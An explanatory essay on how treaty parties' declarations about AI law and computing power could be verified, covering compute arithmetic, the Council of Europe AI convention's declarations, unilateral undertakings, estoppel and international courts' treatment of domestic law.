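# Verifying what treaty parties declare about their AI rules and computing power

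## States' declarations about AI: what they claim and who checks them

In treaty practice, a declaration is a formal statement that a state makes about its own law, facilities or activities, either to the treaty's other members or to a body that the treaty sets up. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their chemical plants, and most states with nuclear material declare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members of an agreement on artificial intelligence could similarly declare what their AI law requires, how that law measures the size of an AI system, how many AI chips they hold and what the chips are for.

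A declaring state usually knows far more than anyone else about whether its statement is true, and it has reasons to look compliant. It also has authority on some points, since its own legislature and courts decide what its law is. How far foreign inspectors and judges should take its word therefore depends on the kind of claim. For AI, most of those claims ultimately concern computing power.

### Training, chips and FLOP

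A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. To train a language model, software feeds it text, and the model predicts the next fragment, called a token. The software then measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is

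training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the 10^25 in the running example below. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still used as a yardstick, has a rated peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic common in training. Real runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years, to reach 10^25 FLOP, while 10,000 of them would need about a month. Memory is also a constraint. Training a 100-billion-parameter model requires storing the parameters and several working values for each one, which takes about twenty times the memory of a single H100. Developers therefore split the work across thousands of chips, which must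 constantly exchange results. They usually put the chips close together, connected by fast links, in buildings with large supplies of power and cooling.

States own different makes of chip, but they can report their total computing power as one figure by using a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

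Computing power, or compute, is an attractive subject for a treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, sets out the technical case. Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical, so they are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Suppliers can withhold chips, and anyone with access can count them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The Board judges current techniques for looking inside a model too weak to prove much to an outsider about how it works. Outsiders therefore couldn't check a state's declaration that its models are safe the way they could check its chip count.

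### Parties, inspectors and tribunals

A treaty party is a state that has agreed to be bound by the treaty. An inspectorate is the body that checks what parties declare. It may be an international organisation with its own staff, as in the nuclear and chemical cases, or the other side's officials, as in the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. Inspectors establish facts by visiting sites, counting objects and reading records, and they report what they find. A tribunal, which may be a standing court or a panel of arbitrators, decides legal disputes between parties, such as what a clause means or whether a party has broken it.

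Suppose inspectors find 40,000 chips in a building, a quarter of them leased to a foreign company. Counting the chips is the inspectors' job, but whether the host state "holds" the leased ones under the treaty is a legal question, which a tribunal may have to answer if the parties disagree. In practice these roles overlap, because inspectors need some interpretation of the treaty before they know what to count, and judges often have to settle facts, sometimes by relying on inspectors' reports.

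A tribunal can also act only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and many security treaties send disputes to a political body instead. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia addressed the jurisdiction of international courts in a recent joint statement, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

The Scientific Advisory Board defines verification broadly, as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". The methods it lists are human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms, and protection for whistleblowers. The Board notes that the EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but it says outside checks are still needed. The same reasoning should apply when a government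 passes on what its companies have told it.

### State A and its four claims

Imagine a country, State A, that has joined an agreement on AI compute and sends the other parties a declaration with four parts.

| What State A declares | Kind of claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Its law requires a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP | What the law says and means | The statute, regulations, official guidance, court rulings |
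| (2) The law is in force and enforced | Mostly whether the law is applied | Commencement date; licences granted and refused, inspections, penalties, staff and budget |
| (3) It holds 200,000 H100-equivalents at five sites | What physically exists | Site visits, serial numbers, purchase and shipping records, power use, satellite images |
| (4) No unlicensed run has taken place | What physically happened, plus a legal label | Records of how the chips were used, and a search for chips outside the declaration |

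The licence rule looks the easiest to check, because anyone with a good translator can read a statute, but State A's account of what the text amounts to needs to be checked separately. China's current rules show why. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 asks developers to validate safety during training, but is only guidance. The binding duties are in other instruments, chiefly the Interim Measures for generative AI services, and apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. A government that declared "our rules call for safety validation during training" could cite a real document and still give a reader abroad the wrong idea of what developers there must do. Zhao also doubts that simply publishing a model's weights clearly counts as providing a service to the public. Resolving that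 doubt requires someone with authority over Chinese law, or a foreign body prepared to form its own view, rather than chip inspection.

A state that says its law is in force and enforced is making two claims. The first is a point of law that the official gazette will normally settle. The second is about conduct, and the text of the law is almost no evidence of that, though budgets are some. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, report that the main US federal agency for testing AI has about $15 million a year and its British counterpart nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in the year they looked at and British developers released one. In China they find wide legal powers over technology companies, but with supervision split among the cyberspace regulator, several ministries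 and the state planning commission. These findings don't prove that a given rule goes unapplied, but they do help an inspector decide where to look more closely.

The accuracy of a declaration also depends on when it is made. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced milestones under its voluntary accord with AI companies, including SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. If the United States had declared that day that outside auditors monitor its leading developers, the accord alone would have shown only that the developers had promised to hire them.

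State A's legal authority has no bearing on its chip count. Its legislature can decide what needs a licence, but the number of chips is a matter of fact, and a foreign inspector who counts 170,000 chips rather than the declared 200,000 has no special reason to defer to the state. The figure for the five declared sites may be false, or it may be correct while the declaration omits a sixth site. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have long distinguished between these two problems.

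State A's last claim, that no unlicensed run has taken place, is the hardest of the four to verify because it requires showing that something did not happen on any chip within reach. At the speeds assumed above, all 200,000 H100-equivalents together would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half. A hidden stock of 2,000, only 1% of the declared total, would reach that threshold in under five months. The chips do not have to be in State A either, since developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions, as the Scientific Advisory Board mentions. The US government also takes this possibility seriously. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, which now reach overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

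Whether a training run is "unlicensed" also depends on the law. An inspector might establish that a company in State A used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^24 to refine it. Whether that counts as one run above the threshold or two below it depends on the counting rules in State A's law and in the treaty. The parties could therefore agree on every physical fact and still disagree about whether the declaration is true.

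One claim can be true while another is false, so confirming one does little to confirm the others. A state might have an excellent law but no regulator, or count its chips accurately but have a loophole in its law. If it reports that its regulator refused no licences last year, an inspector cannot tell from that alone whether every applicant qualified, nobody trained a large model, or developers who needed licences didn't apply.

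Much therefore depends on wording a declaration so that someone can test it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, treats turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task. It then describes three complementary ways to verify such claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The word "enforced" in State A's declaration is very vague. An inspector could more easily check a claim such as "The regulator decided fourteen applications this year and inspected four sites."

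### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

State A has no real-world counterpart yet. Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no agreement in force that limits AI compute, and the two countries that matter most have so far only agreed to talk.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during trade talks that month, according to a statement by China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Trump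 and Xi endorsed both the dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later.

The two governments then published slightly different accounts. The White House announced that the sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes beside the American one, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and an AI incident channel. The state news agency's bulletin, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), also uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. These differences are trivial, but they arose within a day, over a commitment a few lines long, and no body is responsible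 for deciding which account is right.

Neither the US nor China has made clear which incidents would trigger a notification. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government needs a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on a threshold for telling each other. Lee and Hedlin find no such duty to report in US federal law. Even this modest channel would depend on each state's own rules and on whether companies follow them.

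After the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. His description is so far the only public account of this oral agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

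Limits on compute look some way off. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reported that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said before the September summit that export controls on advanced chips were not part of the AI talks. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Lee and Hedlin expect the two countries to take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. Still, the governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So far, most of the formal declarations about AI that states have made to one another are under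 the Council of Europe's AI convention, which sets no limit on compute.

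## When a declaration binds the state that makes it

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must keep activities involving an AI system, from its design to its retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also declare how it will deal with private companies, and the three declarations on file are the nearest real equivalent to State A's statements about its own law.

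### The duty to declare

Article 3(1) requires a party to apply the whole convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, subparagraph (b) requires only that the party "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, the party must declare to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe how it intends to do this. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the substantive duties, to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It may amend its declaration at any time.

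The looser option was a concession. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) reviewed the published negotiating documents and concluded that regulating private actors only indirectly had lowered the level of protection. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) gives legal certainty and transparency as the reasons for requiring a declaration. It adds that a party need not pass new legislation, because administrative and even voluntary measures can be enough. The drafters expected states that chose the looser option to develop their approach over time, which probably explains the open-ended right to amend declarations.

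That right is limited. A party could send a letter to switch from Chapters II to VI to "other appropriate measures", but whatever it declares, it must still address the risks from private actors and may not cut back its existing human rights obligations.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) allowed the EU to ratify, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). In September the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported that no one else had ratified. Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from the Council's members. The treaty then takes effect on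 the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so it cannot be in force before January 2027.

In the meantime, signatories have a lighter duty. Portfolio notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the general rules on treaties, requires them not to do anything that would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty they have signed.

### What a reviewer could test in the three declarations

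Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces all three declarations. The EU made its declaration when it ratified the convention, while Norway and Ukraine made theirs when they signed it.

| Declarant | What it declared about private actors | What a reviewer could test | What the wording leaves open |
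|---|---|---|---|
| EU, May 2026 | It will apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on AI | Whether each duty has a matching rule in the Act, and whether that rule applies yet | Development work before a system reaches the market; what other EU law adds |
| Norway, September 2024 | It shall apply Chapters II to VI | Whether some Norwegian measure gives effect to each duty for private companies | Which laws or measures those are |
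| Ukraine, May 2025 | It shall take "other appropriate measures" | Whether any measure exists and addresses the risks | Which measures, by when, and whether companies must obey them |

The EU's declaration gives reviewers the most to check because it names a statute. But its wording is narrower than the convention's. It refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, whereas the explanatory report's list of lifecycle activities also includes design, data collection and model building. A reviewer should ask what covers a company that develops a system in the EU and sells it only abroad. The 2025 proposal for the EU's internal decision, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*, provided for implementation "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The declaration does not contain that word, and it mentions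 other EU law only as something that "may also apply". Reviewers should work from the declaration because the EU addressed that text to the other parties.

Norway made the broadest commitment but supplied the least information. To check whether Norway is meeting it, a reviewer would have to go through the chapters one duty at a time. For example, Article 8 calls for transparency measures, including measures to identify AI-generated content, so a reviewer could ask which Norwegian rule does this for private companies. If Norway could not name one, it would be falling short of its commitment.

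Ukraine's declaration mostly repeats the words of Article 3(1)(b). A voluntary industry code might satisfy the declaration, and a reviewer would struggle to show that Ukraine had broken it unless Ukraine did nothing.

All three declarations are promises about future conduct, unlike State A's chip count, which reports a fact.

### Exclusions, reports and disputes

Large parts of AI activity fall outside the convention, so even a party that complies fully may have nothing to report on them. The convention excludes national defence altogether (Article 3(4)). Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests (Article 3(2)), which raises the question of who decides what counts as security. According to the explanatory report, this exception applies only as far as an activity relates to those interests. The convention therefore still covers ordinary police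 work and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

Article 3(3) matters most for compute because most training runs happen before a system is available for use. The article excludes research and development at that stage from the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's report, a released system should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development. A model that a company trains and keeps to itself could stay outside the treaty indefinitely.

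Article 23 sets up a Conference of the Parties, where government representatives are to consult periodically on problems of implementation, including the effects of any declaration. The Conference may make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. These are not binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public and private actors, in a format the Conference decides.

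Each party must set up its own independent oversight body (Article 26), and there is no international inspectorate. If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice (Article 29), so neither can take the other to court without its consent. For now, the Conference is the most likely place for anyone to challenge a declaration.

### Reservations, interpretations, notifications and undertakings

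States attach several kinds of statement to treaties, with different legal effects. A reservation excludes or modifies the effect of a provision for the state that makes it. Under the Vienna Convention, any statement with that purpose is a reservation, whatever the state calls it. An interpretative declaration gives a state's view of what a provision means, without changing the obligation. A notification informs the other parties, or the official who keeps the treaty's records, of a fact or a choice, and the treaty may attach a consequence to it. For example, a party that notifies the Secretary General that it is leaving the AI convention stops being a party a little over three months later. A unilateral undertaking is a promise that creates an obligation by itself, without a treaty.

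Courts decide for themselves what kind of statement a state has made, whatever the state calls it. When Switzerland joined the European Convention on Human Rights, it attached what it called an interpretative declaration about the right to a fair trial. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights treated the statement as a reservation, found it too vague to be valid and ruled that Switzerland was bound by the right in full.

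Labels could mislead readers of the AI convention too. The convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal states, but Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, the Dutch database's log of changes, records the EU's text under a heading that means "added reservation". The EU's statement on private actors is better understood as a choice between options that Article 3(1)(b) offers. If a party declared that it would take no measures on private companies, its statement would be a forbidden reservation because it would remove the obligation.

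Once the convention is in force, a declaration under Article 3(1)(b) will draw its legal force from the treaty. How much force it will have is debatable, but a party's choice is probably binding until the party formally changes it. Norway wrote that it "shall apply" the chapters, and the clause would provide little legal certainty if a party could ignore its own choice without amending it. However, a party has to declare how it "intends" to implement the obligation, which suggests that the declaration describes plans.

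### Promises that bind without a treaty

The leading cases on unilateral undertakings are the *Nuclear Tests* cases, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1974. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and France refused to take part in the proceedings. But in 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would move its tests underground after that summer's series.

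The Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France and that there was nothing left to decide. It reasoned that good faith requires a state to keep a public commitment that it intends to be binding. The commitment binds the state even if no other state accepts it, replies to it or gives anything in return. The Court also held that France had not kept an arbitrary power to change its mind.

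This reasoning is weakest on intent. France had never told the Court that it meant to take on a legal obligation, and Judge de Castro, who dissented, thought the statements were political. The scope of the promise also mattered. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

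In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew ten Guiding Principles from the case law. A declaration, oral or written, can bind a state that makes it publicly and shows the will to be bound. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always commit their state, and other officials can do so within their field. The terms must be clear and specific, and in case of doubt the obligation should be read narrowly. A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

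A declaration may fail to bind a state because its terms are unclear. Rwanda's justice minister told the UN Commission on Human Rights in 2005 that her country would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. In *Armed Activities (Congo v. Rwanda)* the following year, the International Court accepted that a justice minister could in principle bind her state in this way, but it found the statement too general, with no definite timetable. The oral understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would face the same difficulty. An oral understanding can be binding, but neither government has published words specific enough to enforce.

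Judges are also more cautious when a state had an ordinary way to commit itself. In the *Frontier Dispute* between Burkina Faso and Mali (1986), a chamber of the Court declined to treat remarks by Mali's president as a binding promise, partly because the two countries could have made an agreement instead. The same argument applies to Norway, which made its declaration "in accordance with" a convention it has signed but not ratified. Norway therefore probably meant to take on the obligation only if it becomes a party.

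When State A declares that its law requires a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP, it describes the law on a given day but does not promise to keep it. If State A wrote "we will maintain this requirement and will not raise the threshold" and meant to be bound, it would have made a unilateral undertaking. Other parties that want this commitment should ask State A to state it explicitly, because a court is unlikely to infer it from a description of the law.

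### What estoppel adds

Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear statement if another state has legitimately relied on it and would suffer from the reversal. The state that made the statement need not have intended to create an obligation, so estoppel can cover statements that fall short of a promise.

In 1965, Britain gave Mauritian ministers assurances about fishing rights around the Chagos Archipelago and the islands' eventual return. The tribunal in the *Chagos Marine Protected Area* arbitration (2015) held that Britain could no longer deny that these assurances were legally binding, because it had repeated them for decades and Mauritius had relied on them. Bolivia failed with a similar argument against Chile in 2018. The International Court of Justice found that Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position, to its own detriment, because of Chile's statements about negotiating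 access to the sea.

Suppose State A declares that its licensing law covers chips leased to foreign companies, and State B therefore drops its demand to inspect those chips. If State A later argues that the law never covered them, State B has a good case for estoppel, but a state that read the declaration without changing its conduct does not.

Estoppel can also prevent a state from denying a fact it has declared, but it doesn't make the declaration true. If State A declared 200,000 H100-equivalents but its buildings contained only 170,000, it might still be unable to deny the higher figure in a dispute with State B.

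### The declaration does not bind those who check it

These rules determine what State A owes. They do not determine whether an inspector, a tribunal or another party must accept State A's statement as correct, though the phrase "binding declaration" tends to blur the two questions. Under the Guiding Principles, one state's declaration creates no obligations for other states unless they have clearly accepted it.

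A binding declaration gives reviewers more to do. If State A has committed itself to a licensing law, an inspector has a standard to measure it against, but she has no duty to believe that the law exists or that the regulator applies it. The AI convention fits this view, since the Conference of the Parties is supposed to examine the effects of declarations. State A also could not invoke estoppel against an inspector by pointing only to its own earlier statement. It would need a representation from the other side, such as a written assurance that the inspectorate had accepted the declared figure.

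However, a party that doubts State A's account would be wise to say so in writing, because its silence could be taken as acceptance. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case (1962), the International Court held Thailand to a map that placed a disputed temple in Cambodia, largely because Thai authorities had received the map in 1908 and had not objected for decades.

### When the declared statute changes

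The EU's declaration identifies the AI Act by its number, date and full title. Ten weeks after making it, the EU amended the Act.

The amendment, known as the digital omnibus on AI, was already well advanced when the EU ratified the convention. Negotiators had reached a provisional deal, described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, eight days earlier, on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The member states' governments approved it on 29 June, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reported. The final regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

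Its preamble attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a before-and-after comparison on an independent website, lists eleven changes. These bear most directly on the declaration:

| Subject | AI Act when the EU made its declaration | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and migration | Duties apply from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
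| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Duties apply from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Prohibited practices | Eight | Ten, with bans on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus also strengthened enforcement, so it did not weaken the Act in every respect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new powers for the EU's AI Office to demand information, inspect premises and fine companies. But the omnibus did give private companies 16 more months before the main duties on hiring tools and similar systems apply.

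The EU departed from its declaration if the reference to the AI Act means the text as it stood on 15 May 2026, because that text had high-risk duties starting in August. If the reference means the Act as amended from time to time, then in theory no amendment could conflict with the declaration, even one that removed every duty in the Act.

The EU declared that it will apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI, with the AI Act as the means. This wording fits neither reading very well. It suggests that an amendment matters only if it leaves one of those obligations without a rule to implement it. The convention's general approach supports this interpretation, since it leaves parties free to choose their measures but requires them to give effect to its provisions. Under the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use a change in its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty.

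If the AI convention were in force, a reviewer should therefore concentrate on the period up to December 2027. Article 16 of the convention calls for risk management, including documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. The AI Act's detailed rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply to a private company's hiring software. The EU would have to show that other rules, perhaps in data protection or employment law, are enough to satisfy Article 16 in the meantime. It may well be able to, but its declaration does not name any such rules.

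Another state probably could not use estoppel to hold the EU to the August date. The provisional deal was public before the EU made its declaration, so relying on the old timetable would have been hard to justify.

The official record may also stay out of date. Overheid.nl's log listed no amended EU declaration at the start of September 2026. The log had taken almost four weeks to record the original, so the EU may have filed an amendment that was not yet listed, but it had no duty to do so because Article 3(1)(b) permits amendments without requiring them. Even if the convention entered into force in January 2027, the EU's first report would not be due until the end of 2028, after both postponed dates had passed.

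State A could avoid most of these problems by attaching a dated copy of its statute, separately stating the rule it promises to keep, and agreeing to notify the other parties of amendments before they take effect. If its legislature later abolished the licence, State A would be in breach even though its declaration still cited the right law. A compute treaty would probably have to require this form, because states that choose their own wording have a reason to be vague. For example, almost no change to Ukrainian law could put Ukraine in conflict with what it declared.

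## How international tribunals treat a state's account of its own law

When State A tells the other parties that its law requires a licence for large training runs, a tribunal may have to decide what the law means and whether it satisfies the treaty. State A deserves some deference on what the law means because its legislature wrote the statute, its regulator works with it every day and its courts have the final say on it, whereas the tribunal's judges may be reading it in translation.

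State A has no such advantage in judging whether its law satisfies the treaty. It agreed on the treaty's text with the other parties, so it has no more authority over that text than they do. If each party could decide for itself whether its law was good enough, the same clause would require different things of different states, and a state would be in breach only if it admitted it. A tribunal can therefore accept everything State A says about its statute and still rule against the state.

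### Why domestic law is no excuse

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The principle is older than the Convention. Tomka, Howley and Proulx (2015), in *International and Municipal Law before the World Court*, cite a 1923 decision of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. Germany had breached the Treaty of Versailles by keeping an English ship, the *Wimbledon*, out of the Kiel Canal, and the court held that Germany's neutrality orders did not excuse the breach. The Permanent Court later applied the same principle to constitutions.

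Rulings by a state's own courts do not excuse its breach of a treaty. Belgium sued Senegal under the UN torture convention for neither prosecuting nor extraditing Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad. Senegalese courts had held in 2000 and 2001 that they lacked jurisdiction, and Senegal did not pass the necessary legislation until 2007. The International Court of Justice decided in 2012 that neither fact justified the breach. On this reasoning, a party to an AI treaty could not excuse an unlicensed training run by saying that its constitution keeps regulators out of private laboratories.

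The Convention's one narrow exception, Article 46, lets a state escape a treaty if its consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who can conclude treaties.

States keep some freedom over how they comply. Costa Rica built a road along its border with Nicaragua without assessing the environmental impact, and argued that an emergency exempted it. The International Court had already accepted that each state may decide in its own law what such an assessment contains. But as Tomka and colleagues report, the Court held in 2015 that this freedom did not include deciding whether to carry one out, so an emergency exemption in Costa Rican law did not remove the obligation. A compute treaty might similarly let State A choose the form of its licence, but not whether developers need one.

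Some treaties make compliance depend partly on domestic law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to expel a foreigner who is there lawfully only by a decision "in accordance with law", so an expulsion that breaks the state's own immigration statute also breaks the treaty. A compute agreement that prohibited "training without the licence that national law requires" would work the same way. The tribunal would have to establish what national law requires, and State A's reading of its own law could decide the case.

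### Domestic law as a fact

The classic statement on how international courts treat domestic law comes from *Certain German Interests in Polish Upper Silesia* (1926). Poland had agreed in the Geneva Convention of 1922 to protect German property in the part of Upper Silesia it gained after the First World War. It then applied a 1920 Polish law there and took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów.

The Permanent Court wrote that national laws are "merely facts which express the will and constitute the activities of States". It said its role was not to interpret the Polish law as such, but that nothing prevented it from deciding whether Poland was meeting its obligations to Germany in applying that law. A later judgment in the same dispute, available in the WorldCourts database, records that the Court found the taking of a factory contrary to the Geneva Convention.

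International tribunals treat national law as a fact, so someone has to prove what a statute provides. Their judges are presumed to know international law but not the law of every country. A tribunal also cannot strike down a national statute. In a 1932 case about the Memel Territory, the Permanent Court found that an official act was contrary to a treaty but added that this did not deprive the act of effect in domestic law. If State A lost a case over its licensing statute, the statute would stay in force until State A's own institutions changed it.

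The comparison with ordinary facts is limited because a statute's meaning, unlike the number of chips in a building, depends on how the people with authority over the statute interpret it. Tomka and colleagues quote Giorgio Gaja, an Italian scholar and judge, who thought that calling another system's rules facts went too far because it seemed to deny that they were law. Judges often have to interpret foreign statutes, and three years after the Polish case the Permanent Court explained how it would do so.

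### Following the national courts

Before the First World War, Serbia and Brazil sold French investors bonds that promised payment in gold francs. The paper franc later lost about four-fifths of its gold value, and both governments kept paying in paper francs. France took up the bondholders' claims, and the Permanent Court decided the *Serbian Loans* and *Brazilian Loans* cases on the same day in July 1929.

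Part of the defence was that French law prevented creditors from insisting on gold for payments in France. French courts had wavered on this but had settled on the rule that a gold clause was void in a domestic transaction and valid in an international one. The Permanent Court adopted the French courts' position, writing in the Serbian case that "it is French legislation, as applied in France, which really constitutes French law." The bondholders won payment in gold in both cases, as a British MP noted in a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1930).

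The Brazilian judgment, in WorldCourts (1929), explains more fully that a court is not really applying a country's law if it applies that law differently from the way the country itself does. An international court must therefore pay the "utmost regard" to the decisions of national courts. If those decisions are "uncertain or divided", it chooses the reading it considers closest to the law.

France and Brazil had agreed that the Court "shall not be bound" by national courts' decisions. The Court decided that this clause still left it free to follow those decisions, because ignoring them and working out the best reading itself might lead it to apply rules that nobody in France applied.

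In the loans cases, the Court deferred to judges who had decided real disputes, and it accepted the French government's account of French law because that account matched their decisions. State A may have no such decisions to cite, since an AI licensing statute could be in force for years before a court has to interpret it. The other parties would then have only the ministry's or regulator's account of the statute, and the loans cases provide little guidance on how much weight to give it.

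### What Congo won and lost in Diallo

The International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)* comes closer to State A's situation because the disputed reading came from a government. Diallo was a Guinean businessman who had lived in Congo, then called Zaire, for 32 years. He was trying to recover large debts from the state and oil companies when the prime minister signed an expulsion decree against him in October 1995. The authorities arrested him five days later, held him for 66 days and deported him the following January.

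Guinea argued that the president should have signed the expulsion decree, that the government should have consulted the National Immigration Board, and that the decree should have given reasons. It said each failure broke Congolese law, and therefore also the treaties that require expulsions to follow the law.

On the signature, the wording of the statute supported Guinea, because a 1983 immigration order gave the power of expulsion to the president. Congo replied that its 1994 constitutional act had transferred such powers to the prime minister, even where nobody had amended the older laws. In paragraph 70, the Court said that each state interprets its own law in the first instance, and that the Court does not in principle replace that interpretation with its own, especially when it comes from the highest national courts. In exceptional cases, where a state puts forward a "manifestly incorrect"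 interpretation, particularly to gain an advantage in a pending case, the Court adopts the proper one.

The Court accepted Congo's reading of its own law, though it acknowledged that one could dispute that reading in theory. Guinea had not contested that the reading matched the general practice of the time, and Congo had produced other expulsion decrees signed by the prime minister.

The same decrees helped to defeat Congo on the next point, because they all cited an opinion from the Immigration Board, as the 1983 order required, and Diallo's decree did not. Congo didn't deny that it had failed to consult the Board. The Court also found that Diallo's decree gave no real reasons, because it mostly repeated the statute's general language about public order and added a vague reference to economic and financial matters. The expulsion was therefore not in accordance with law.

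Diallo's detention was also unlawful. Congolese law allowed the authorities to detain someone awaiting expulsion only if he was likely to evade it, for 48 hours at a time and up to eight days in total. Congo could not show that anyone had considered whether Diallo was likely to evade expulsion, or had reviewed his detention every 48 hours. According to its own summary, the International Court of Justice was unanimous on both the expulsion and the detention. The Court also examined Congolese company law, going back to a decree of 1887, and voted nine to five to reject Guinea's claims about Diallo's rights in his two companies.

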